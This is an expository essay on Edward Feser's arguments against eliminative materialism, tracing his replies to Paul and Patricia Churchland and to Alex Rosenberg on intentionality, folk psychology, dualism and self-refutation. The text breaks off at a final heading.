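# Edward Feser's critique of eliminative materialism, from the Churchlands to Alex Rosenberg

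## What eliminative materialism denies, and Feser's answer to the Churchlands

Eliminative materialism, or eliminativism, is the view in the philosophy of mind that common sense is badly mistaken about the mind, and that at least some of the mental states it recognises, such as beliefs and desires, do not exist. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* adds that such states have no role in a mature science of the mind. Most materialists think that beliefs are real and are brain states, whereas eliminativists think that only the brain states exist. The best-known defenders of the view are the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, a married couple. Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, goes further and denies that any thought is about anything.

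Edward Feser is an American philosopher and a Thomist, meaning that he works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who built on Aristotle. In a comment under his blog post *Churchland on dualism, Part IV* (2010), he called himself "an old-fashioned Aristotelico-Thomistic metaphysician". He argues that materialism leads to eliminativism, which nobody can state without presupposing what it denies, and that materialism must therefore be false. This is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects a premise because it leads to absurdity.

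Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states, as when someone says that Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Anna's thought is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition, in this case that it will rain. If she hoped or feared that it would rain, her attitude would be different but the proposition would be the same. Intentionality is the "aboutness" of a thought, word or picture, its being directed at something beyond itself. The term has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Intentionality is puzzling for a materialist partly because people can think about Superman or next year, and neither can have had any effect on their brains.

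Feser relies throughout on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between derived, intrinsic and as-if intentionality, which he illustrates in *Eliminativism without truth, Part I* (Feser, 2013). The sentence "Snow is white" has derived intentionality, because it is about snow only when English speakers use those marks or sounds that way. The thought that snow is white has intrinsic intentionality, since nobody has to use it to convey anything for it to be about snow. When people say that a ball "wants" to get to the bottom of the driveway, they are talking as if the ball had a desire. This as-if intentionality is a convenient fiction, and it is the only kind that a thoroughgoing eliminativist can accept.

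Feser adds that a sentence is a sign and also something else, such as ink, whereas a thought is just its content. Searle's distinction does not depend on this claim, which materialists who identify thoughts with brain states would not accept, because a brain state has a weight and a chemistry just as ink does.

### Churchland's argument of 1981

Paul Churchland gave eliminativism its standard formulation in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), which begins with the claim that folk psychology is an empirical theory, as open to refutation as any other. Ordinary people explain and predict each other's behaviour with remarkable success, and in his view explanation and prediction require laws, at least rough ones. He lists several, such as that for any person x and any proposition p, if x fears that p, then x desires that not-p. If x believes that p, and also believes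 that if p then q, then x will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. If x wants p, believes that q would bring p about, and is able to bring about q, then x will bring about q unless x has a conflicting desire or a better strategy.

Churchland then compares the laws of folk psychology with the laws of physics. The law that a body with mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m relates states of the body through arithmetical relations between numbers. Similarly, the laws of folk psychology relate states of a person through logical relations between propositions. Churchland concludes that intentionality is a structural feature of the concepts in this particular theory, not a mystery of nature. He also argues that introspection can't save the theory, because people describe what they find in themselves with the concepts they have learned. In the same way, ancient people described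 the sky with the concepts of a mistaken theory, and were just as certain that they saw a sphere of stars turn around them every day.

If folk psychology is a theory, it could be false, and Churchland gives three reasons to suspect that it is. The first is that it explains too little. It offers almost no account of mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the function of sleep, the speed of memory, or how a fielder runs down a fly ball. Learning is especially hard for it to explain. Folk psychology treats learning as storing and handling propositional attitudes, but infants have to learn how to handle those attitudes, so there must be some more basic kind of learning.

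Churchland also argues that folk psychology has stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, but over the last two or three thousand years they have come to explain only human beings and the higher animals this way. Even there, he thinks, we explain one another's conduct hardly any better than Sophocles did. Finally, he argues that folk psychology does not fit the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience form a connected account of what a human being is, and beliefs and desires have no visible place in it.

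This lack of fit is why Churchland expects science to displace folk psychology rather than reduce it. In a reduction, a newer theory preserves the older one by showing what its objects really are, as molecular biology did when it explained genes in terms of DNA. In a displacement, the newer theory rejects the old objects altogether, as happened to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. In 1981 Churchland claims only that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination" and that the evidence does not yet support a stronger conclusion.

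Functionalism was one popular way to resist eliminative materialism. It defines a mental state by its causal role, regardless of what the state is made of, so a failure to find beliefs in the chemistry of the brain would matter little. Churchland answers with a parody. Alchemists held that spirits such as "mercury" ensouled metals and gave them their shine. A late alchemist could have saved the doctrine by calling "ensouled by mercury" a functional state, that of shining, melting when heated, and so on, and declaring it independent of chemical detail. The parody shows that the functionalist's defence could protect a bad theory, but not that folk psychology is one. Churchland himself grants folk psychology a good deal of predictive success.

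He also speculates about what might replace talk of beliefs, to make the idea easier to conceive. In one scenario, engineers link human brains directly. The two hemispheres of a single brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres. On a conservative estimate, these carry more than 200 million bits a second, while spoken English carries fewer than 500. People linked in this way might give up language and still understand each other.

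The complaint about explanatory failure is the weakest of the three. Nobody uses beliefs and desires to explain sleep, and a theory is not false because it does not explain matters outside its range. Churchland concedes that the failures do not yet prove folk psychology false. The misfit with physical science is a more serious complaint, and Feser partly agrees with Churchland about it.

Patricia Churchland's analogy with vital spirit has become the standard reply to the charge that eliminativism refutes itself. Her husband credits it to her paper *Is Determinism Self-Refuting?* He also cites her criticism of Jerry Fodor, who held that even infants and animals think in an inner language. The philosopher Serdal Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*, describes the couple's strategy as bottom-up, working from the brain to the mind, but also drawing widely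 on the social sciences. Her later books extend this strategy to morality, free will and responsibility.

In his polemical book *The Last Superstition* (2008), Feser discusses the Churchlands as part of a larger argument about matter and mind. Aristotle held that natural things have final causes, ends toward which their nature directs them. On the mechanistic conception of matter, which Feser traces to the founders of modern science, matter has no built-in purposes or directedness. But minds plan, imagine and refer, and all of these are directed at something. Feser concludes in the fifth chapter that matter so conceived could never explain a mind. One can then either give up the claim that such matter is all there is or deny that minds have any directedness. The sixth chapter presents the Churchlands as having chosen the second option, and draws on autobiographical details from a published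 interview with them. Under his post *Churchland on dualism, Part III* (2009), Feser recommended that interview to readers as an example of "lunatic consistency".

Feser and Paul Churchland agree that intentionality has no place in the mechanistic picture. Churchland takes this as a reason to doubt intentionality, whereas Feser takes it as a reason to doubt the picture. Feser's inference works only if eliminativism is impossible to accept, rather than merely strange.

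### Does the eliminativist refute himself?

The quickest objection to eliminativism is that Churchland contradicts himself by believing that there are no beliefs. Feser does not rest his case on this objection, and grants in the 2013 post that an eliminativist can simply stop using the words "I believe that". But he argues that eliminativists replace those words with others that carry the same commitments. In *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, Feser (2009) compares eliminativists who do this to a white-collar criminal who would never mug anyone but is happy to embezzle.

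Churchland sets out a fuller version of the objection at the end of his 1981 article. According to this version, a sentence is only a string of marks or noises unless it expresses a belief, an intention to communicate and a knowledge of grammar. If eliminativism is true, there are no such states, so the statement of eliminativism is meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland replies that the argument is only as good as its extra assumption, a theory of meaning based on beliefs and intentions, which an eliminativist can reject along with the beliefs.

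Churchland illustrates the point with a story about vital spirit, the substance that supposedly distinguishes living things from dead ones. In the story, a seventeenth-century thinker denies that vital spirit exists. A vitalist answers that the denial refutes itself, because without vital spirit the speaker would be dead and his words would mean nothing. The vitalist has begged the question by assuming that only vital spirit could keep the speaker alive. Churchland thinks that anyone who says "you must have beliefs in order to deny them" makes the same mistake.

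Churchland's comparison with vitalism is a good reply to an objector who builds beliefs into the definition of meaning. In his introductory book *Philosophy of Mind*, Feser (2005) answers that the two cases differ. Opponents of vitalism rejected one theory of life but never denied that life exists. Eliminativists deny that believing, assuming and thinking exist at all, and denying is itself something of the same kind. Feser adds that when Churchland accuses his critics of "begging the question", he is already describing them as assuming something.

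A critic of vitalism could point to creatures that feed, grow and breed, and could describe them without mentioning vital spirit, long before anyone had the biochemistry to explain them. Biologists can now also explain how these processes work. To match this, an eliminativist would have to describe what it is to assert something, or to be right about it, without relying on the concept of meaning, which no one has done.

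Churchland has a possible answer here. He accepts that brains learn, steer bodies and exchange information, and in one of his scenarios a spoken sentence is a flattened projection of a far richer brain state. He rejects the description of such a state as "believing that p". On this reading, he keeps the phenomenon and rejects only a theory of it, as the critic of vitalism did. Whether the reading is fair depends on whether believing is part of the data or part of a theory about the data. Feser holds that folk psychology describes the data, which any acceptable theory must account for. Churchland's remarks about introspection and the turning heavens are meant to deny that folk psychology describes the data.

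Even so, using the word "information" risks implying intentionality. Writing about Rosenberg, Feser observes that intentionality does not require propositions. A brain state has it if it points to one thing and not another. If Churchland's richer brain states can represent the world well or badly, they have intentionality. His position is then consistent, but he still needs to explain in physical terms how they come to have it. If they cannot represent the world well or badly, it is hard to see how a neuroscientific theory held by such a brain could be better than a mistaken one. The 1981 article targets propositional attitudes and does not clearly commit Churchland to giving up representation altogether. The charge of incoherence is therefore weaker against him than against Rosenberg, who does give up representation.

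Feser has also tried to state the objection in a form that begs no questions. In a blog comment of January 2015, which another blogger reposted as *Incoherence Objection against Eliminative Materialist Theories vis-a-vis Intentionality*, he sets it out in five steps:

1. Eliminativists use expressions such as "truth", "theory" and "illusion" to state their view.
2. They can do so coherently only if they accept intentionality or can explain those expressions in wholly non-intentional terms.
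3. They do not accept intentionality.
4. They have not produced the explanation.
5. So they have not shown how their position is coherent.

None of the premises asserts that intentionality is real, so Churchland's complaint about question-begging does not apply to this version. The conclusion is correspondingly modest, since it allows that someone may still supply the missing explanation. Feser says that this is impossible, but he leaves that claim out of the argument. His reductio of materialism needs the claim, though, because a position that nobody has yet stated coherently might still be true.

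Feser defends the stronger claim in the 2005 book. Some eliminativists suggest that we lack the concepts today, as an ancient Greek lacked those of quantum mechanics. Feser compares them to someone who insists that 2 + 2 = 23 and that future mathematicians will make sense of it. He says that whatever those mathematicians are doing, it will not be addition. Likewise, he argues, anything that counts as a theory must represent the world as being some way. But eliminativists dispute that representation is essential to theories, and the comparison persuades only those who already agree that it is as essential to them as the rules of addition are to addition.

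The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised the self-refutation objection before Feser did, in *Saving Belief* (1987). Feser reports that Rosenberg considers hers the best presentation of it. Some opponents of eliminativism don't use the objection. William G. Lycan, for example, accepts that folk psychology is a theory and defends the reality of propositional attitudes without appealing to self-refutation.

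Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg on naturalism*, complains that eliminativists dismiss or ignore the objection. His explanation, which he takes from Victor Reppert and William Hasker, is that materialists suspect their own view will end in eliminativism and want to keep that option open. But Churchland discussed the objection in print in 1981 and again in 1998, when he conceded that eliminativism conflicts with the vocabulary in which people now state it. According to Tümkaya, who quotes the passage, Churchland took such conflicts as a measure of how deep the proposed change goes. Present-day folk psychology may not allow a coherent denial of itself, but a successor need not have the same limitation.

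Tümkaya supports this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's comparison of inquirers to sailors who rebuild their ship plank by plank while it is afloat. We can likewise use the old concepts while replacing them. Tümkaya adds that people judged many scientific theories unintelligible before those theories succeeded. These are reasonable grounds for patience, but he concedes that critics are right to keep demanding a concrete alternative language.

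Other parts of his defence make eliminativism milder than its name suggests. He reports that the Churchlands would have been content with the label "revisionary materialism", and he proposes to treat the view as a call to free scientific psychology from folk categories, more than as a thesis about what exists. He also writes that beliefs, as commonly understood, are brain states, and that little depends on whether we keep the name, but this implies that beliefs exist. The milder view avoids the charge of self-refutation because it no longer denies what Feser says nobody can coherently deny. For the same reason, Feser cannot argue against materialism by showing that this view is absurd.

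### Feser on Churchland's case against dualism

Feser defends a form of dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly material. In December 2009 he began a series of posts on how Paul Churchland's textbook *Matter and Consciousness* (revised edition, 1988) treats dualism.

Feser (2009), in *Churchland on dualism, Part I*, first objects to Churchland's selection of arguments for dualism. Churchland lists arguments from religion, introspection, the irreducibility of mental phenomena, and parapsychology. Feser says that hardly any dualist philosopher relies on religion or parapsychology, while the book omits Descartes' arguments that the mind could exist without anything material and that the mind, unlike matter, is indivisible. It also omits what Feser considers the older tradition's chief argument, which is based on the universality and precision of abstract thought. This is a fair complaint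 about a textbook, but it doesn't establish whether the missing arguments are any good.

In the next post, *Churchland on dualism, Part II*, Feser takes up introspection. Dualists say that a sensation does not seem like activity in nerve cells. Churchland replies that an apple's red skin does not look like an array of molecules reflecting certain wavelengths of light either, but it is one. Feser answers that "red" can mean either the quality a normal observer experiences or the physical property of the apple that causes the experience. Science has identified only the physical property with molecules and light. When early modern thinkers adopted the mechanistic conception of matter, they placed the experienced quality in the observer's mind rather than in the apple. Feser argues that if matter has no such qualities, then neither does the brain, which is also matter. Churchland's example therefore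 counts against him, provided that physics has left nothing out of its description of matter. Feser allows that a materialist might divide qualities between mind and matter differently, but asks to be shown how.

Churchland gives four arguments against dualism, the view that mind and body are separate substances. First, Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities needlessly, favors one kind of substance over two if one is enough to explain the mind. Second, neuroscientists can explain a good deal in detail, while dualists have no comparable account of how an immaterial mind operates. Third, reasoning, emotion and consciousness all depend closely on the brain, which Churchland thinks "comes close to being an outright refutation" of dualism. Fourth, human beings are the product of a purely physical process of evolution.

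Feser's central reply, in *Churchland on dualism, Part III*, is that these points would count against an empirical hypothesis, but dualism is not one. Plato, Aquinas and Descartes were trying to prove that the mind cannot be material, much as a mathematician tries to prove a theorem. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people checked it for mistakes rather than asking whether it was the best explanation of the evidence. These philosophers also held that the soul has no parts and is not made of any stuff, so the missing account of how mind-stuff works would have no mechanism to describe.

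Feser gives the same answer to another of Churchland's arguments in the 2010 post. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red, and she learns something when she first sees it. Churchland replies that Mary could also know everything about "ectoplasm" and still learn something. Feser answers that for Descartes the mind is conscious thought, so nobody could know everything about it without knowing what seeing red is like. A reader objected in a comment on the post that treating intentionality as basic still fails to explain it. Feser agreed that he treats it as basic and argued that it could not be anything else.

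The dispute rests on a disagreement about method. Feser accuses Churchland of scientism, here the assumption that all rational inquiry is a kind of empirical science. Tümkaya answers that the Churchlands follow Quine, who held that philosophy and science are continuous and that nobody can step outside the whole of human knowledge to judge it. If Quine is right, no demonstration in metaphysics is completely safe from scientific discoveries. Feser can fairly ask for an argument for that view, but he can't just assume it is false when he declares the evidence irrelevant.

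The dependence of thought on the brain is the hardest of the four points for a dualist. Feser says that Aquinas and his followers always regarded sensation and imagination as bodily, and held that the intellect needs the images that imagination supplies, so they would expect a blow to the head to disturb thinking. He compares thought to the word "bark", which no longer conveys its meaning if the ink is smeared or the sound is muffled. Yet studying the ink cannot settle whether the word concerns a dog or a tree, or whether it means anything at all. The physical properties are necessary but not sufficient for the word, and Feser thinks the same may be true of the brain and human thought, however closely the two vary together.

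The analogy shows that a thing can depend on matter without being only matter, so materialism does not follow directly from the effects of brain damage. But it does not establish that brains are like ink. The word "bark" gets its meaning from the people who use it, and no one outside a brain uses the brain in that way. A materialist can add that these people and their habits are physical too, so the meaning of "bark" may still depend only on matter, though on more of it than the ink. Feser's reply defends dualism against one kind of objection but does not prove it, and he says himself that the attempts to prove it may or may not succeed. To go further, he needs an argument that thoughts have a precision of meaning that no arrangement of matter, however large, could have.

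## Rosenberg's denial that thoughts are about anything, and Feser's charge of incoherence

Paul Churchland argued against the propositional attitudes, but he may have meant to keep some other kind of representation in the brain. Alex Rosenberg rejects all representation, arguing in *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), a book for general readers, that no sentence, thought or brain state is about anything. He had outlined the case in an essay, *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009).

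Rosenberg calls his outlook scientism, the view that only what science describes is real or can be known. He deliberately adopted the word, which most people use as an insult. His central principle is that the physical facts fix all the facts. He holds that everything is made of fermions and bosons, the two families of elementary particles, and that whatever the facts about them leave unsettled is not a fact. Physics has not appealed to purposes in its explanations since Newton, so Rosenberg concludes that there are none anywhere, even in human minds. He also rejects God, free will, the enduring self and objective morality. He trusts physics this far because of its record of explanation, prediction and technology, which he thinks would otherwise be an inexplicable coincidence.

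Feser answered in a magazine review, *Scientia ad Absurdum*, and in ten blog posts called "Reading Rosenberg", which ran from October 2011 to April 2012. According to Feser's roundup, the posts cover Rosenberg's case for scientism and his treatment of purpose, the origin of the universe, evolution, morality, introspection, the aboutness of thought, and consciousness. Feser thinks that Rosenberg sees the consequences of scientism more clearly than other atheist writers do, but has no good argument for it. In the review, he remarks that metal detectors find coins better than any other method, but it does not follow that only coins exist. Rosenberg could reply that physics, unlike a metal detector, applies to every object. But Feser's point is that physics might describe every object and still leave out any aspects that can't be treated mathematically.

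### The Paris neurons

Suppose someone is thinking about Paris. If thoughts are brain states, this thought is a group of neurons, a clump of matter inside a skull. Paris is a much larger clump of matter somewhere else. Rosenberg asks how the first clump can be about the second. Feser (2012) takes up the question in the ninth part of his series and accepts most of what Rosenberg goes on to say.

A picture of Paris is about Paris partly because it looks like Paris, but the neurons involved in thinking about Paris don't look like it. A red octagon at a junction doesn't look like stopping either. It means "stop" only because people have agreed to treat it that way, and nobody has made such an agreement about the neurons. Another part of the brain could interpret the neurons, as a driver interprets the sign, only if it represented them as standing for Paris. That part would then itself be about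 the neurons and about Paris, and its aboutness would also need explaining. Adding a third group of neurons to interpret the second would raise the same problem.

The regress could stop only at a piece of matter that is about something by its own nature. Rosenberg says physics rules this out, because there are only particles and combinations of particles, and none of them is about anything else.

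One reader of the book objected, in Whereof One Can Speak's *A Guide to Reality, Part 13*, that the regress refutes only the proposal that some neurons get their meaning from other neurons that interpret them. Aboutness might arise differently. If certain neurons lead a person to answer "Roxy Music" when asked which group Bryan Ferry was in, perhaps that is enough to make those neurons about Roxy Music.

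Rosenberg (2015), in *Disenchanted Naturalism*, considers this kind of answer, on which aboutness is a matter of causal role. He replies that if no clump of matter is about anything, piling up more clumps and connecting them causally will not help. But elsewhere he accepts that a whole can have properties its parts lack. Feser (2011), in *Reading Rosenberg, Part V*, reports that Rosenberg's earlier book *Darwinian Reductionism* gives the example of water, which is wet although no single molecule is. Wetness consists in relations between the molecules. Rosenberg therefore can't dismiss a causal account of aboutness just because individual neurons aren't about anything. He has to show that causal relations of the relevant kind would not be enough for aboutness.

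### Sea slugs, rats and introspection

Rosenberg also argues from neuroscience that the brain can do its work without aboutness. His main example is Eric Kandel's research on learning in the sea slug. Brief training makes signals pass more easily across the slug's synapses, the junctions between its neurons. Longer training also switches on genes that build new synapses, and the slug then retains the new response for longer. Rosenberg sees these changes as nothing more than new circuits that respond to new inputs with new outputs. Kandel later found the same kinds of change in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory, in rats and then in humans. Human brains have far more neurons in far more complicated circuits, but Rosenberg says they work in the same way.

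In *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*, a later essay from Duke Science & Society, Rosenberg also draws on the work that won John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser a Nobel Prize in 2014. O'Keefe discovered place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The Mosers discovered grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which fire at regularly spaced points as the rat moves about. The researchers could tell from this firing where a rat was, where it was heading and how fast, without looking at it. Rosenberg says that the firing is a map for the experimenters but not for the rat, which never decodes it and is simply driven by it. The pulses that record a smell are the same kind as those that record a place, and differ only in their causes and effects. He concludes that neither rats nor people have anything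 like beliefs, which would have to combine with desires by virtue of their content.

These experiments support Rosenberg's materialist opponents at least as well as they support him. The neurons' firing varies with the rat's position, and the rat relies on it to find its way, which is close to what many of these opponents mean by representation. Rosenberg doesn't call it representation because nothing inside the rat reads the map. But that demands an inner interpreter, and he argued in the case of the Paris neurons that an inner interpreter could never explain aboutness.

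Feser answers Rosenberg's comparison of people to sea slugs by pointing out that people, unlike slugs, talk, write books and argue about philosophy. These activities are the standard examples of intentionality, so Rosenberg assumes what he is trying to prove when he leaves them out of the comparison. If human and slug neurons work alike, a critic can conclude that intentionality involves more than neurons.

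Feser had made a more general objection in the previous post, *Reading Rosenberg, Part VIII* (2012). There he returns to his comparison of the brain with a written word. Nobody could find the word's meaning by studying only the marks, but that is no reason to deny that it has one. He also borrows an example from the psychologist Jerome Kagan. As a viewer walks up to Monet's painting of the Seine at dawn, the scene dissolves into patches of colour, but nobody infers that there was no scene. Feser holds that persons, not neurons, think. Failing to find thought in neurons therefore counts against its existence only if one already assumes that any thought must be found there. He adds that this position does not require dualism.

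A critic of the 2009 essay had similarly argued that people who use language might have beliefs even if their brains do not work with propositions. In the comments that the National Humanities Center (2009) published with the essay, Rosenberg answered, "How do we do it then, if not with our brains?" But runners run with their legs even though no muscle in a leg runs, and belief could likewise be a state of a whole person in a particular environment. This is enough to block the inference from what neuroscientists have failed to find in neurons to the conclusion that people have no beliefs. It does not answer Rosenberg's argument from physics, because on his view a person and an environment are just larger clumps of matter.

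Rosenberg also has to deal with introspection, since it seems obvious to people that their thoughts are about things. He cites two findings against relying on introspection. In blindsight, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they identify the colours and shapes of objects there at rates better than chance. In experiments by Benjamin Libet, subjects pressed a button whenever they wished and noted when they felt the decision to press it. They felt the decision on average 0.2 seconds before the movement, but activity in the motor cortex began 0.5 seconds before it.

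Feser replies that the researchers know a blindsight patient lacks visual experience only because the patient says so, and the patient knows it by introspection. Patients are also right when they say they feel as if they are guessing. Blindsight disproves a different assumption, that nobody can take in visual information without experiencing it. Feser says the brain activity Libet measured would undermine conscious choice only if it were the total cause of the action, which the experiment does not show.

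He is right that these results don't make introspection worthless. They may show that people are poor judges of what causes their behaviour, and Rosenberg says he cited Libet only to weaken confidence in introspection. But neither finding bears directly on whether thoughts are about anything. A patient who cannot explain why the word "red" came to mind may still be talking about the colour of the object.

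### What Feser accepts, and the dirt under the rug

Feser accepts Rosenberg's argument from physics conditionally. If the mechanistic conception of matter is right, no material thing has any aboutness of its own, and anyone who also holds that only such matter exists must conclude that intentionality does not exist.

But one could reject the condition, or deny that matter is all there is. Feser lists four positions that Rosenberg's book does not discuss:

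- Aristotelians hold that directedness is a real feature of matter. This is Feser's own position, and it allows the sensations and mental images of animals to be both material and about things. He thinks that human conceptual thought needs something more than matter.
- Cartesian dualists accept the mechanistic picture of matter and place intentionality in an immaterial mind, or at least in immaterial properties.
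- Panpsychists hold that all matter has mental properties of some sort.
- Idealists deny that there is any matter and say that only minds exist.

Rosenberg thinks the success of science lets him set such views aside. In the book he weighs five hundred years of scientific progress against what he calls "cute conundrums" about the mind, and says these must contain mistakes even if nobody can find them. He reasons that science has explained everything else, so it will presumably explain the mind too.

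Feser calls this reasoning a delusion, and *Reading Rosenberg, Part X* (2012) illustrates it with a child who has to get rid of the dirt in a house. He sweeps the dirt from each room under the living-room rug, until there is a visible lump. When his brother asks how he will deal with the lump, he says he will use the same method, because it has worked everywhere else. But the method works only by putting dirt under the rug, so it cannot remove the dirt already there.

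Feser argues that early modern thinkers defined science to exclude purposes and experienced qualities, moved both into the mind, and then claimed that science had explained the material world without them. Their successors now expect the same method to work on the mind itself, which Feser compares to trying to get rid of the dirt under a rug by sweeping it under the rug.

This image is most persuasive about colours and warmth, since physicists did leave the experienced qualities out of their account of surfaces and molecules. It fits the history of biology less well. Darwin explained why animals have features that suit their way of life by describing a process that produces this suitability, not by saying that it exists only in the minds of observers. Rosenberg thinks that Darwin abolished purpose, but he acknowledges that other naturalists think Darwin showed how purpose could arise from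 purely physical causes. If they are right, science has already explained one kind of directedness without treating it as existing only in the mind, and it might explain intentionality in a similar way.

### The reductio, concept by concept

Feser and Rosenberg agree that scientism leads to eliminativism. Rosenberg accepts eliminativism as strange but true, while Feser argues that it cannot be true because eliminativists need concepts that make no sense without meaning. He goes through these concepts one at a time.

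Rosenberg's most important concept is illusion, which he uses to explain away whatever seems to count against him, including the evidence of introspection. But an illusion represents things as other than they are. If nothing represents anything, nothing misrepresents anything either, so there are no illusions.

Truth also depends on meaning. "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" is true and "Water is composed of silicon" is false, but if English speakers used the words differently, the first might be false and the second true. Feser contrasts these sentences with the string "Trghfhhe bgghajdfsa adsa", which is neither true nor false because it means nothing. If Rosenberg is right, the sentence about hydrogen and oxygen has no more meaning than the string, so neither it nor any other sentence in a chemistry textbook or in Rosenberg's book can be true.

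Logical consequence also depends on meaning. If all men are mortal and Socrates is one of them, then he is mortal too, but this conclusion follows from the two premises only because of what the three sentences mean. If they were random strings, none would follow from the others. So if nothing has meaning, no argument is valid, including any argument for eliminativism.

Finally, Feser says that theories, observations and evidence also presuppose intentionality. An eliminativist could partly answer this by appealing to physical correlations, since the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature whether or not anyone takes it to mean something. But the reading is evidence for a theory only if it bears on what the theory claims, and a theory that claims nothing cannot be confirmed or refuted. Feser's argument about truth is his most basic, since logical consequence and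 evidence both matter because of their connection with truth. To answer it, an eliminativist would have to replace the ordinary notion of truth with one that serves the same purpose without relying on meaning, and Feser complains that Rosenberg's 2011 book offers no replacement.

Rosenberg's account of the illusion's origin raises the same difficulty. He says human ancestors survived because they became good at predicting one another's behaviour, using a "theory of mind" that treats people's thoughts as being about things. According to *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science* (van Woudenberg 2020), Rosenberg repeats this story in a later book and adds that the theory, though completely false, solved problems of trust and cooperation. Feser objects that predicting something, or treating a thought as being about something, already involves representing it in a certain way.

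Feser finds another inconsistency in Rosenberg's claim that "history is bunk". Rosenberg argues partly that people and institutions are in arms races, each adapting to the others, so the past is a poor guide to the future. He also says that historians explain events by plans and purposes that never existed, and that nobody ever really thinks about the past. Feser asks how Rosenberg can then know about the five hundred years of scientific progress on which his scientism rests. This is a serious problem for the claim that nobody can think about the past, because an argument from the track record of science requires someone to think about that record. It does not affect the argument about arms races, which allows historians to know what happened even if they cannot predict what will happen next.

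Rosenberg tries to make his view easier to accept by comparing the brain to a film and to a computer. A film is a series of still photographs that appears to move because the photographs follow one another quickly. Similarly, he says, the brain consists of circuits that are about nothing, but their outputs suit the circumstances so well that the circuits appear to be about those circumstances.

Feser asks what it means for an output to suit its circumstances. If it means representing them accurately, the intentionality is real. If it means only that the circumstances caused the output, Rosenberg has to say why these causes matter and not the countless others stretching back indefinitely in time. A sea slug's responses also suit its circumstances, apparently without giving the slug any illusion of aboutness. Feser adds that we can recognise the motion in a film as illusory because we have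 seen real motion elsewhere, whereas Rosenberg says there is no real intentionality to compare with the illusory kind. This last point is weaker, since people have the concept of a ghost even if there has never been one. But Rosenberg cannot use this example, because, as Feser notes, having a concept of something that does not exist is itself a case of intentionality.

### Does materialism lead to eliminativism?

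Even if eliminativism is incoherent, materialism could still be true. To refute materialism, Feser must show both that materialism entails eliminativism and that eliminativism is incoherent. Rosenberg agrees with him about the entailment, but most materialists do not. They think intentionality is real and consists in complicated physical facts, just as heat is real and consists in the motion of molecules. Steinmetz's *Problem of Intentionality* quotes Jerry Fodor, who described this as a research agenda to explain how minds that are material objects could have the properties they do.

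One prominent attempt is teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others developed from the idea of biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by doing so. Similarly, a state of a frog's brain might be about flies because earlier states of that kind helped frogs catch them. The state can also be mistaken, as when the frog snaps at a pellet. The account appeals only to causes and effects over many generations, yet it seems to explain how a brain state can represent the world correctly or incorrectly.

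Rosenberg thinks that a materialist can explain intentionality only by appeal to natural selection, and that this explanation fails. The flies that frogs caught were also food and small dark moving things. Evolutionary history does not settle which of these the frog's brain state is about, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. Rosenberg infers that since natural selection cannot give a brain state a unique propositional content, the state has no content at all.

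That inference is too quick, because a state's content can be rough. Even if there is no fact as to whether a state is about flies or small dark things, it is still not about Paris. Feser also cannot accept the absence of a unique proposition as proof that there is no intentionality, because he says in the fifth post that intentionality requires only directedness toward an object.

Feser rejects such theories for his own reasons, and criticises one of them in *Dretske on meaning* (2010). In the fifth post he argues more generally that many reductions are really eliminativism in disguise. Feuerbach said that God is a projection of the human mind, and nobody would call this a version of theism that reveals God's true nature. But not every reduction is like Feuerbach's. A projection could not have created the world, so hardly anything that theists believe about God would be true of it. DNA,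 by contrast, does most of what biologists had expected genes to do. Whether a physical account of belief preserves beliefs or abolishes them depends on how much of what we say about beliefs remains true on that account, so each account has to be judged separately.

Feser thinks the remaining reductions are really Aristotelian. If a brain state has the function of indicating flies, regardless of anyone's interests, he would say it is directed toward something beyond itself, which the mechanistic conception of matter rules out. Rosenberg agrees, writing in the 2015 essay that if natural selection produced real purposes, Aristotle would have been right.

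A defender of teleosemantics can answer that a heart's function is a fact about why hearts exist, and that this fact consists entirely of births, deaths and ordinary physical causes. If believing in functions of this kind is enough to make someone an Aristotelian, a materialist can accept the label without changing anything in physics. If Aristotle's final causes are something more, Feser has to show that intentionality requires them. He cannot show this just by pointing out that physicists do not mention purposes, since they do not mention hearts either.

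## Whether eliminativism can be stated without contradiction

Rosenberg first answered the charge of incoherence in December 2009, in his reply to the comments on his online essay. One commentator had argued that knowledge is a kind of belief, so if there are no beliefs, nobody can know that materialism is true. Rosenberg called such objections "puerile" and compared them to Samuel Johnson kicking a stone to refute Bishop Berkeley, who denied that matter exists. He pointed out that he never writes "I believe that", and said that the brain stores information and misinformation, though not as sentences or propositions.

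Rosenberg also placed the objection in a long line of philosophers' puzzles, beginning with Zeno's argument that nothing can move. People reasonably kept believing that things move long before anyone could say where Zeno had gone wrong, and Rosenberg wants to leave the puzzles about the mind to neuroscience in the same spirit. But Zeno's critics could describe what they saw without using any idea they rejected, while Rosenberg's critics say he cannot describe his evidence without using ideas he rejects.

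Feser replied that Rosenberg was issuing a promissory note. Rosenberg offers arguments for eliminativism, although on his view no argument is valid in the ordinary sense, and neuroscientists have not supplied a replacement for validity. Feser added that leaving the problem to neuroscientists begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether neuroscience could solve this kind of problem at all.

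### Correcting maps

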